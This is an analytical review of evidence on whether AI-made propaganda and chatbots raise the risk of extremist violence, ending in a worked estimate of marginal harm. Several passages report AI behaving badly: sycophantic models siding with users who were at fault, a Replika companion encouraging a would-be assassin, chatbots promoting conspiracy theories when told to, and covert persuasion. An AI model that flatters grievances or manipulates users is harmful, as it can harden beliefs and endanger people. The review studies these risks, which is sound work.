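The tools are cheap and easy to use, so cost and difficulty don't explain the slow adoption. Wells compares extremists with organized criminals, who quickly took up AI for fraud and fake identity documents. Perhaps propagandists have gained less from it. The comparison is loose, though, because a fraudster can measure success in money and has no ideology that using AI might violate. These observations go out of date quickly, and adoption could speed up as the technology becomes part of everyday life for young supporters.

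### Attention and trust

Some terrorism scholars think warnings about AI propaganda are overstated. They accept that AI makes material faster and cheaper to produce, but they see little sign that it makes terrorists much more capable. In their view, people filter messages through existing beliefs and relationships and ignore most of what they see. The economist Herbert Simon also observed in 1971 that abundant information makes attention scarce. Because AI gives advertisers, entertainers and counterterrorism agencies more content too, extremists may have to produce more just to keep the audience they have.

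This is a good reason not to count posts, but AI-made posts can still increase exposure to extremist content. Extremist posts compete with everything else in a feed, so an AI-made post adds an exposure when it displaces a football clip rather than another extremist post. Views are also very unevenly distributed online, so someone who can make 100 videos instead of 10 has more chances to make one that many people watch.

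The skeptics also cite earlier warnings that did not come true. President Obama said in 2009 that al-Qaeda and other groups wanted to launch a cyberattack on the United States, yet investigators have still not confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to any terrorist organization. History gives less reason for skepticism about propaganda, since terrorists were quick to exploit newspapers, television and social media.

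Using AI can also make followers trust propagandists less. Baele and Brace identify a "legitimacy hazard", in which a cleric or ideologue loses authority when followers learn that a machine produced the work. They also describe "authenticity depletion", in which a group that relies heavily on synthetic content comes to seem hollow. In both cases followers think less of a source because it seems artificial, so the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

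Some jihadists have such concerns. The Moscow bulletin set off an argument among Islamic State supporters about whether they could use tools that "disbelievers" had trained. They blurred the presenter's face in later videos, apparently because of a religious prohibition on creating lifelike beings. In June 2025 an article in *Voice of Khorasan*, a magazine of the group's Afghan and Pakistani branch, called the use of AI a personal religious duty. The magazine's publisher soon retracted that description but left the rest of the article in circulation. Some researchers attribute the retraction to ridicule from other jihadists.

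A group can avoid many of these drawbacks by having people write its theology and speeches and using AI only for unofficial channels. Other movements may not face them. Far-right accounts shared AI images of muscular Irishmen during and after the Dublin riots of November 2023, and Baele and Brace note that the images were obviously fake. They were meant to raise morale, so it hardly mattered that nobody believed they were real.

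### Audiences with little existing material

Premise 3 is weakest for small groups, less common languages and new causes. Baele and Brace quote the terrorism researcher Miron Lakomy, who considers the shortage of skilled propagandists one of the most important bottlenecks in terrorist communication. AI can save labor for a large organization with a media department, but three people without a designer or fluent writer might have published nothing without it. Baele and Brace think one person can now make an entire magazine in a day.

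Extremist groups that produce more content still need an audience for it. If 200 people follow a channel, ten times as many posts will mostly reach the same 200 people. Some languages have little propaganda partly because few of their speakers are online, and many of those who are online can read a more widely used language. Some gaps in supply therefore also reflect low demand or limited internet access.

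Even a movement with plenty of content has none, at first, about a new event. When the Dublin riots began, for example, no existing anti-immigrant image showed them. Someone who can produce a striking picture of such an event within minutes may reach people who are searching for news and have no interest in extremist archives.

The campaign for Muhammad Qasim, a preacher whose supporters present him as the Mahdi, a messianic figure in Islam, may be an example of a small movement using AI to reach a large audience. It published in several languages and used deepfakes in which well-known imams appeared to endorse him. Baele and Brace report that its three most common hashtags had more than 540 million views on TikTok. That figure counts views rather than people, and it includes every video with those hashtags, whether or not AI was used to make it. Fake accounts also promoted the videos, so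 the views can't all be attributed to AI production. The figure also doesn't measure how many viewers came to support violence.

Broekaert and Clarke argue that even a handful of new or newly motivated supporters could have serious consequences. An estimate of marginal harm therefore shouldn't assume that AI-made content displaces existing propaganda at the same rate for everyone. Nearly every AI-made item probably replaces something similar for an English speaker who already follows Islamic State channels. Most AI-made items could be new to someone whose language or cause has hardly any propaganda, though that audience is probably much smaller.

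## Whether a chatbot acts more like content or like a companion

Premise 4, that AI output affects people the way existing material does, is a reasonable assumption for an AI-written pamphlet but a riskier one for a chatbot, which responds to its user. If friends draw people into violence partly by listening, agreeing and staying in touch, a chatbot that does some of these things could affect people in ways that a magazine can't, and research on magazines and videos would be a poor guide to its effects.

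### The case for AI as a radicalizing environment

Counterterrorism agencies mostly treat AI as an instrument that extremists misuse. In *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) argues that an ordinary chatbot can also be an environment that shapes someone's grievances and intentions, even when no extremist is involved. He proposes five mechanisms. A chatbot tends to agree with its user, and the user can become attached to it. Each session starts where the last one ended, so views that once seemed extreme gradually come to seem normal. The conversations are private, so nobody notices the change. Finally, users experience the resulting beliefs as their own, and those beliefs are hard to challenge because there is no preacher or forum to discredit.

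Varga says that some of these mechanisms rest on documented properties of chatbots, while others extend existing theories to a new setting. The authorities can only disrupt radicalization that someone has noticed, so his observation that every disrupted case was at least partly visible is weaker support for his argument about privacy than it looks. Varga runs a company that has developed a system for monitoring people's conversations with AI, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

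*Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst and Obaidi, 2026) describes four stages of radicalization. According to a University of Copenhagen summary (2026), algorithms first expose people to extreme content, and repeated exposure then reinforces the new attitudes. In the third stage, online communities and even AI-generated "peers" create bonds that resemble group membership. In rare cases, violence follows.

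The first two stages mainly concern recommendation systems, for which the YouTube evidence was mostly reassuring. The third is new because it suggests that software could substitute for the group itself. But the paper is a review and a proposal that combines earlier models of radicalization with research on AI. It does not test whether people pass through the stages, and, like the earlier models, it has difficulty explaining the step from belief to violence.

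Other analysts expect less dramatic effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) writes that AI "will not transform terrorism overnight" and is more likely to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning.

### Which parts of a friendship a chatbot can supply

Company is the easiest part of a companion's role for a chatbot to fill. A chatbot is available at any hour, responds to what the user has just written, and in some versions remembers earlier conversations. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 30% of teenagers reported having serious conversations with an AI instead of with real people. A chatbot might have comforted the lonely young men in Sageman's biographies. Whether that would have made them more dangerous depends on the conversations,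 since a harmless companion may reduce a lonely person's need for extremist company.

Someone who has received good advice from a chatbot about homework or taxes for a year may also come to trust it on other subjects, much as he would a friend.

Shared identity is harder for a chatbot to supply. It can write "we", but it doesn't belong to the user's nation or faith and risks nothing for the cause. It also can't exert much of the pressure that a group of friends can, because the user can change the subject or start a new conversation. Several chatbots posing as members of a movement might create a stronger sense of belonging, particularly if the user thought they were people.

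A chatbot may help people find a movement, but it can't vouch for a recruit to a clandestine group, get him across a border or fight beside him. *Large Language Models May Promote Radicalization via Exposure to Extremist Content* describes 896 test conversations with two widely used models about "tradwives", an online community that celebrates traditional gender roles. Apparently harmless requests could bring up potentially radicalizing content and connections. However, the experiment tested what the models wrote, not how people reacted to it, and finding an online community is much easier than joining a violent group.

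These gaps matter less for someone who plans to attack alone. A chatbot could replace some of the encouragement he might otherwise get from acquaintances on a forum, but it is a much poorer substitute for the network that took most of the German fighters to ISIS.

Friends also hold people back. Varga points out that family and colleagues usually object when someone starts talking about revenge, and he argues that conversations with AI weaken this resistance. A worried friend can also call the police, while a chatbot can do so only if its operator has set up a way to report users.

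### Agreement and flattery

AI researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree too readily with its users "sycophancy". Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

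In one experiment by the same researchers, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

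A grievance could plausibly harden this way. But the experiment had no control group that skipped the conversation, so part of the gap may have come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. The conflicts were also deliberately minor, and being less willing to apologize to a friend is very different from wanting to hurt strangers.

Flattery doesn't always push people toward extremes. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave AI advice to people who were leaning toward opposite decisions. Across 1,500 participants, the advice narrowed the gap between the two sides, even though it was sycophantic. Participants seem to have learned from the advice while discounting the flattery, which may be harder to do when the subject is a personal humiliation.

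Developers partly control how much their chatbots agree with users. The New Republic reports that OpenAI partially reversed a sycophantic update to ChatGPT in April 2025, and that Anthropic announced that December that it had significantly reduced sycophancy in its model Claude. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) examined how chatbots respond as a conversation moves from grievance toward extremism. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that the differences were large. Some chatbots reinforced the user's worldview and others deflected or refused, while Claude repeatedly recognized where the conversation was heading and tried to steer it away from extremism. An effect measured with one chatbot therefore may not apply to all of them.

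### What the persuasion experiments found

Chatbots can be more persuasive than professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also moved people 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

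The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI model by 21 pence.

These results count against Premise 4 if it means that AI is no more persuasive than what came before. But on this evidence, AI's advantage has more to do with content than with companionship, and a persuasive chatbot resembles a dense pamphlet that adapts to its reader. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and did so almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Persuasiveness closely tracked the number of factual claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims could also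 persuade.

Adapting to the reader may matter a good deal. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people who held conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some discussed their theory with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of it, while others read a list of known facts or chatted about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 and the list by only about 1 point. This is fairly direct evidence that a conversation can change beliefs more than static text can, although the comparison was uneven because the chatbot was trying to change each person's mind, while the list gave everyone the same facts.

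In the British policy experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The charity experiment also had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. But a companion that someone talks to every day could renew an effect before it fades, so the effect of a single conversation may understate the effect of a long relationship.

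Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to testing a long relationship. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary version throughout. A third group also used the ordinary version, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

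Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to increases of 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people who supported a basic income of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point increase could be due to chance. Covert persuasion had less effect mainly because the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy.

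Lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue were no more persuaded than others. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect also showed no clear growth from week to week.

The experiment is less reassuring about a user who already has a grievance than about a company that secretly tries to steer its users. The covert effect was small in large part because openings were scarce, but someone with a grievance may raise the subject himself every night. Velez and colleagues note that people who bring up politics tend to be those whose attitudes are hardest to change, but if someone already hates a group, a chatbot only has to agree with him to do harm.

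### Raising belief as well as lowering it

Conspiracy theories resemble extremist content more closely than basic income does, since many extremist movements depend on a story about a secret enemy. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar changes.

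Costello and colleagues also express the 13.6-point rise as a g of 1.19, about 15 times the 0.08 that Wolfowicz and colleagues found for exposure to violent or political media, but comparing the two directly would be misleading. Participants in the Costello study had all picked a theory they were unsure about, so their ratings started close together, with a standard deviation of only about 11 points. With a standard deviation of 20, the same rise would give a g of 0.68. That is still a large change, but among people who had no firm opinion to begin with.

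A second conversation that corrected the false claims easily undid the new beliefs, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Arguing against a theory also made people much less willing to post in support of it online, while arguing for one made little difference. When told to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually did so, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

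The conspiracy experiments give some support to the idea that people are more easily persuaded by a companion they trust. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. However, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, when they should have been easier if familiarity alone gave chatbots a friend's influence. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert effect was somewhat larger among people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither experiment studied people who thought of a chatbot as a friend or partner, the users for whom the companion argument is strongest.

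### From opinions to violence

Changing someone's opinion about basic income is very different from making them willing to kill. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, whereas nearly everyone has a firm view on murder. Supplying many factual claims, the method that works best on policy, also seems poorly suited to persuading people to kill, since a lack of information isn't what stops them.

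Some justifications for violence depend on factual claims. A person who comes to believe that a minority is secretly plotting to destroy the country may see attacking that minority as self-defense. A chatbot that encourages this belief could therefore contribute to radicalization without arguing for violence. But most people who believe in such plots never come to support violence, so a rise in belief doesn't imply a similar rise in support.

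In the debunking experiment after Kirk's death, the conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the killing but had no effect on support for political violence. That support averaged about 12 both among people who had debunked their theory with the chatbot and among those who had chatted about something else. It was already near the bottom of the scale, so it had little room to fall. The result also can't show whether a chatbot could increase support for violence. None of these experiments had a chatbot argue for violence, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one that did.

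Getting people to act is a separate problem from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots urged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The models and strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures.

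That last result fits McCauley and Moskalenko's separation of opinion from action, but it is weaker than it sounds. The second experiment compared only eight strategies, which all had fairly similar effects on signing. With eight data points, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link between changing attitudes and prompting action could have gone undetected.

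A more worrying finding is that the effects on behavior were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the same were true of violence, the main danger would be that chatbots encourage existing sympathizers to act, and studies of changes in opinion would miss it. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, while an attacker may expect to die or spend decades in prison. A method that gets supporters to sign a petition may do nothing to overcome that deterrent.

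### Attackers who used chatbots

In the best-known case of a chatbot encouraging an attacker, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians. He had created a companion called Sarai on the app Replika. Singleton, Gerken and McMahon (2023) report that he exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it and chatted with it almost every night from 8 to 22 December. The court heard that the chatbot had encouraged him.

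Prosecutors said Chail had formed the plan at the start of 2021, about 11 months before the nightly conversations began (Newsio, 2023). He said he had thought about the killing since adolescence and had told only Sarai about it (The New Daily, 2023). His mental health complicates the case further. Hilliard (2023) notes in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* that the psychiatric evidence conflicted on several points. The judge concluded that Chail had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic (Durbin, Mackintosh and White, 2023). Chail received a nine-year sentence, to begin in a high-security hospital.

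The chatbot therefore can't have given Chail the idea, but it may have strengthened his resolve in the last weeks. The case is evidence of motivational use, but it would be evidence of motivational uplift only if he would otherwise have given up, which nobody can know. A human confidant might have talked him out of it or alerted the police, but without the chatbot he might equally have told no one.

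The school attacker in Pirkkala, Finland, seems to have used AI mainly to plan his attack. A court convicted the 16-year-old of three attempted murders for stabbing fellow pupils. It imposed no punishment because a psychiatric evaluation had found him not criminally responsible, and the health authorities ordered involuntary treatment. According to MCAC's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*, police say he made hundreds of AI searches beforehand, including some about how to carry out the attack. Varga reports that the boy used ChatGPT over six months of preparation. That shows he was persistent, but not that the chatbot made him want to attack.

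People making the companion argument most often cite the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, though much of what they cite is still only alleged. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people there, five of them students at the local secondary school. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that over several months ChatGPT built a detailed profile of the shooter, kept track of her grievances and expressed empathy as a friend would. One complaint calls ChatGPT a "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally".

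The lawsuits also concern what OpenAI knew. Its automated systems reportedly flagged the shooter's account for gun violence in June 2025. The complaints allege that several employees recommended contacting the police but that leadership decided only to close the account, after which she opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologized to the community, and the company says it would now refer such an account to the police. These admissions concern how it handled a warning and don't establish that the chatbot influenced her. Varga counts the shooting as violent extremism, but none of the allegations he describes concerns a political or religious cause.

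Varga's other cases are a vehicle bombing in Las Vegas, an attack on a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and an attempted stabbing of police in Tira, Israel. The attackers in Palm Springs and Tira asked chatbots about methods. He accepts that in several of his cases AI was mainly a source of technical information.

The largest collection of cases is from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research center in the Netherlands. Its *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, reports that the center has identified "at least eleven" plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, but it analyzes twelve. The twelfth plot could be older or could fall under "at least", so eleven is the safer minimum for that period.

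ICCT looked for plots in which AI helped with preparation, so its count would not measure how often chatbots motivate violence, even if every plotter had also treated a chatbot as a friend. Citing these eleven plots as eleven people whom AI radicalized would be a mistake.

### Use and uplift

A plotter's use of a chatbot doesn't by itself show operational uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of young men in a country use chatbots and that chatbots have no effect on violence. If 20 young men plot attacks, about 12 of them will be chatbot users. Many of the 12 will probably have asked a chatbot about their plans, because people who use one for recipes and job applications tend to use it for other things too. A researcher who collects plots involving chatbots could find a dozen, even though there are as many plots as there would have been without chatbots.

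Whittaker's figures on terrorists' use of the internet had the same problem, since most other Americans were online too. As chatbots become as common as the internet, nearly every plot will involve one, and the number of such cases will rise even if the number of plots does not. A search engine or an old forum post might have given the plotter the same answer, so to prove uplift a researcher would have to show that without the chatbot he would have given up, failed or done less damage.

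The cases are also rare relative to the number of chatbot users. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If we assume that 200 million of them live in Europe and North America, 11 plots in 22 months is about one for every 18 million users. Knowing that someone talks to a chatbot is therefore almost no help to police in identifying who is plotting an attack.

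This low rate doesn't prove that chatbots are harmless, because terrorism is also rare among people who don't use them. It would be more useful to compare users with otherwise similar people who don't use chatbots, but nobody has done so. The true number of plots is probably higher than the count, which leaves out any in which investigators never found or disclosed the conversations. With so many users, an effect far too small to appear in any experiment could still matter. If chatbots led one in 20 million users a year to carry out an attack they would not otherwise have carried out, 200 million users would mean ten more attackers a year.

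### Chatbots that weaken extreme beliefs

Any such total would also have to subtract the people whom chatbots talk out of violence or the beliefs behind it. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Such conversations also weaken some beliefs central to violent movements. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and found that discussing it with a version of Claude instructed to debunk it substantially reduced their belief.

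In the first experiment on promoting and debunking conspiracy theories, debunking also moved more people by at least 40 points (16%) than arguing for a theory did (7%). This is encouraging because a few large changes may matter more for violence than many small ones. But participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, and a committed extremist may react differently.

The people in these experiments agreed to take part and were paid. Someone who wants his views confirmed may never have such a conversation, because he can leave a chatbot that argues with him and look for one that doesn't. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes early work on chatbots that could help prevent radicalization and direct people to offline support. Such a service would have to attract users who don't think they need help. General-purpose chatbots have an advantage because people already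 use them for other things and may mention a grievance in passing.

The effect of a chatbot also depends on what it replaces. Even a rather agreeable chatbot may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise spend the evening on a neo-Nazi forum, where members would agree with him too and might also urge him to act. The same chatbot could make things worse if it replaced a conversation with a skeptical brother. Displacement could therefore increase or reduce violence, and researchers have not yet measured whom chatbots replace in the lives of those most at risk.

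## A worked estimate of marginal harm

A pamphlet or a chatbot that barely affects the average person could still cause deaths if it reaches millions, or if the few people it does affect are already close to violence. To see how much depends on each step, the six links from production to violence can be condensed into one multiplication:

additional harm = people reached × share whose exposure is additional × change in risk per person × chance that a radicalized person acts × harm per act

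- **People reached** covers production, distribution and exposure. It is the number of people who see AI-made extremist content, which is much harder to find out than the number of posts or views.
- **Share whose exposure is additional** is whatever remains after displacement. The Facebook takedowns suggest that casual viewers often don't replace what they lose, while committed followers often do.
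- **Change in risk per person** is the rise in the probability that someone comes to justify or intend violence. The media experiments bear on this term, as do the persuasion experiments with chatbots.
- **Chance that a radicalized person acts** is often put at less than 1%. Official statistics provide a check.
- **Harm per act** comes from records of deaths and injuries in attacks.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) model AI risk in much the same way in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They multiply how often someone starts an attack, how likely all the steps of the attack are to succeed and how much harm follows. They estimate the risk with little or no AI before adding AI's contribution. They developed the method for cyberattacks and do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects. Extremist content falls between these two cases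 because its harms can include both discrete attacks and a slow rise in public hostility.

Experiments usually bypass the first term, because researchers pay people to read or chat. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. They estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But they thought advertisements were much easier to scale, since a campaign can buy airtime but can't easily get millions of people to start a conversation.

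### A small shift and a rare outcome

As an illustration, suppose that attitudes toward violence follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and that the most extreme 1% of people are above a danger threshold, which puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Suppose also that AI-made content moves everyone who sees it by 0.08 standard deviations, the average effect in the media experiments.

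Moving everyone up by 0.08 is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 2.25, which puts about 1.23% of people above it. The ends of the 95% interval, −0.03 and 0.19, give 0.92% and 1.63%, so the experiments are compatible with anything from an 8% fall in the number of people above the threshold to a 63% rise. If four in five exposures only displace equally effective human-made content, an effect of 0.08 raises the share to only about 1.05%.

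The same shift has a larger relative effect on rarer outcomes:

| Share above the threshold before | Share after a shift of 0.08 | Relative rise | Additional people per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.15 in 10 | 15% | 14,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.23 in 100 | 23% | 2,340 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.37 in 10,000 | 37% | 37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.48 in 1,000,000 | 48% | 0.5 |

A normal curve falls proportionally faster the further out it goes, so a more extreme threshold has more people just short of it for each person already past it. A small average effect can therefore cause a large relative increase in a rare outcome. The absolute increase may still be small, since a 48% rise in an outcome that affects one person in a million adds about one case for every two million people.

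### From attitudes to attacks

If the content reaches a million people and a fifth of the exposures are additional, the number of people above the 1% threshold rises by about 470. If 1% of those 470 eventually act, 4.7 more people take part in violence.

Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 foiled and 3 failed. They killed six people, so the average harm per attack was 0.13 deaths. If each of the 4.7 people acts alone, the estimate is about 0.6 additional deaths for every million people reached, spread over however many years it takes the 4.7 to act.

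One year's death toll doesn't reliably predict the next, because a few very large attacks account for most deaths. Jihadist attacks in the EU killed an average of 0.2 people each in 2025. In Hamid and Ariza's data on jihadist attacks in eight Western countries between 2014 and early 2021, the average was at least 1.5. Using that average would raise the estimate to about 7 deaths. Counting only deaths also leaves out the injured, and jihadist attacks in the EU injured 81 people in 2025.

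### Checking the base rate

In the example, 1% of people are above the threshold and 1% of those act, so one person in 10,000 would take part in violence even without AI. This rate can be checked against official figures, but those vary enormously depending on what is counted.

The low end comes from *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (Sageman, 2021), which puts the number of new "global neojihadis" in Western countries at about 3 per 100 million people a year. British arrests give the high end. The Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026) counts 3,034 terrorism-related arrests in Great Britain in 2025, up from 250 in 2024. But police made 2,779 of the 2025 arrests on suspicion of supporting Palestine Action, a protest group that the government banned in July 2025. Without them, there were 255 arrests.

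The distortion has since grown. The Home Office counted 3,867 terrorism arrests in the year to June 2026, up from 234 the year before. Novara Media's *UK Terrorism Arrests up 1,553% Since Palestine Action Ban* (2026) attributes 94% of the 3,867 arrests to the ban on Palestine Action. Anyone who used the raw totals to measure terrorist violence would conclude that it had increased more than sixteenfold.

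These are the 2025 figures, along with Sageman's estimate, converted to rates using approximate populations:

| What is counted | Number | Per 100 million people a year |
|---|---|---|
| New global neojihadis in the West (Sageman's estimate) | – | 3 |
| Jihadist attacks in the EU, including failed and foiled ones | 24 | 5 |
| All terrorist attacks in the EU, including failed and foiled ones | 45 | 10 |
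| Convictions for preparing terrorist acts, England and Wales | 7 | 11 |
| Arrests for planning or committing an attack, EU | 96 | 21 |
| All terrorism-related convictions, England and Wales | 62 | 100 |
| Terrorism-related arrests without Palestine Action, Great Britain | 255 | 380 |
| All terrorism-related arrests, Great Britain | 3,034 | 4,500 |

If we spread the example's one person in 10,000 over 50 adult years, we get 200 people per 100 million a year. That is twice the rate of terrorism-related convictions in England and Wales and about 18 times the rate of convictions for preparing an attack. The example would match the rate for all convictions if about 0.5% of people above the threshold acted at some point in their lives, and the rate for preparing an attack if about 0.06% did. The lower share would cut the 4.7 additional people to about 0.3.

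The true share of attackers is probably higher than 0.06%. The Home Office counts only the most serious offense in each trial, so a terrorist convicted of murder would not appear among the seven people convicted of preparation. The figure also omits attackers who died and people who were never caught. Still, 1% looks high for attackers, though reasonable for terrorism offenses in general, which include sharing publications. An estimate's harm per act has to match the definition it uses, because multiplying the number of people convicted of any terrorism offense by the deaths in a typical attack would count someone who shared a magazine as an attacker.

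### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. It omits the number of people reached because the result is proportional to that number.

| Change to the example | Additional people who act, per million reached |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.7 |
| 5% or 100% of exposures are additional | 1.2 or 23 |
| Average shift of −0.03 or 0.19 | −1.5 or 13 |
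| Average shift of 0.36 or 0.68, as in some conversations with chatbots | 29 or 80 |
| Same average shift of 0.08, but only 5% of people move | 0 to 100 |
| Effect fades to 57% or 15% of its initial size | 2.6 or 0.6 |
| Ten exposures add up without fading | 107 |
| More people at the extremes than on a normal curve | 2.4 |
| 0.06% of people above the threshold act | 0.3 |

The change in risk per person is the most uncertain input, partly because the average shift is uncertain and partly because the same average can be distributed across people in different ways. In the example everyone moves by 0.08 standard deviations, but the average would be the same if 5% of people moved by 1.6 and the rest didn't move. If all of that 5% had started with below-average support for violence, none would reach the threshold, and the share above it would stay at 1%. If they had all started within 1.6 standard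 deviations below the threshold, all would cross it, and the share would rise to 6%. If they were a random selection, it would rise to about 2.1%. The average shift is 0.08 in all three cases, so even a perfect measurement of it would leave most of this uncertainty in place.

Effects probably vary between people, since a few participants in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues changed their beliefs much more than average. Nobody has shown that the people whose beliefs change most are the ones closest to violence.

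#### Fading and repetition

The example also assumes that the shift lasts, and its chance of acting covers a lifetime. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues on immigration policy, 57% of the effect of a single chatbot conversation remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher had almost the same initial effect, which faded at almost the same rate. In the British experiments on policy, only about 15% of the effect remained after five to ten months. If the shift shrank that much, the 4.7 additional people would fall to 0.6, unless they acted soon after the exposure.

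Repeated exposure would raise the estimate. If ten exposures each had an effect of 0.08 and the effects added up fully, the share above the threshold would reach 6.3%. That is an extreme assumption, but the media experiments can't rule it out because they didn't test repeated exposure.

#### The shape of the tail

Much of the relative rise at extreme thresholds comes from assuming that attitudes are normally distributed. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and more people at the extremes. If attitudes follow one with the same standard deviation, a shift of 0.08 raises the share above any high threshold by 12%, whether the threshold is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. A t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has even more people at the extremes, and the rise at 1 in 10,000 is only about 2%.

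Attitudes toward violence probably don't follow a normal curve. In most surveys, a large share of people choose the lowest possible answer, and a scale with a fixed maximum can't distinguish a sympathizer from a fanatic if both choose the highest answer. The 37% figure shows only that a small average effect can mean a large relative rise in a rare outcome, not that it will.

#### Attitudes standing in for acts

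An attitude scale predicts terrorism better if its questions are about terrorism specifically. Wolfowicz and colleagues note that researchers have used many different proxies for radical belief, and that a measure of attitudes has to match the behavior it is meant to predict. They also cite research on ordinary crime in which low self-control, thrill-seeking and deviant peers affected whether people with criminal attitudes acted on those attitudes. People whose opinions are changed by extremist content, but whose friends and self-control stay the same, may therefore be less likely to act than existing radicals.

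Exposure could also lead people who were already radical to act. In the example, 10,000 of the million people reached are already above the threshold. If exposure raised their chance of acting from 1% to 1.1%, and a fifth of exposures were additional, two more people would act even if no one new crossed the threshold. A fuller formula would add this group separately. It could easily be larger than the group of new radicals, because people who already support violence are more likely than the rest of the population to look for extremist content.

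#### A larger effect for dialogue

A single open conversation produced a shift of 0.36 in the basic income experiment. The 0.68 comes from the conspiracy experiment, rescaled to an ordinary spread of opinion. With these shifts, the example gives 29 and 80 additional people, respectively, instead of 4.7. Both are probably too high for violence, which neither experiment tested. A million conversations are also harder to bring about than a million video views.

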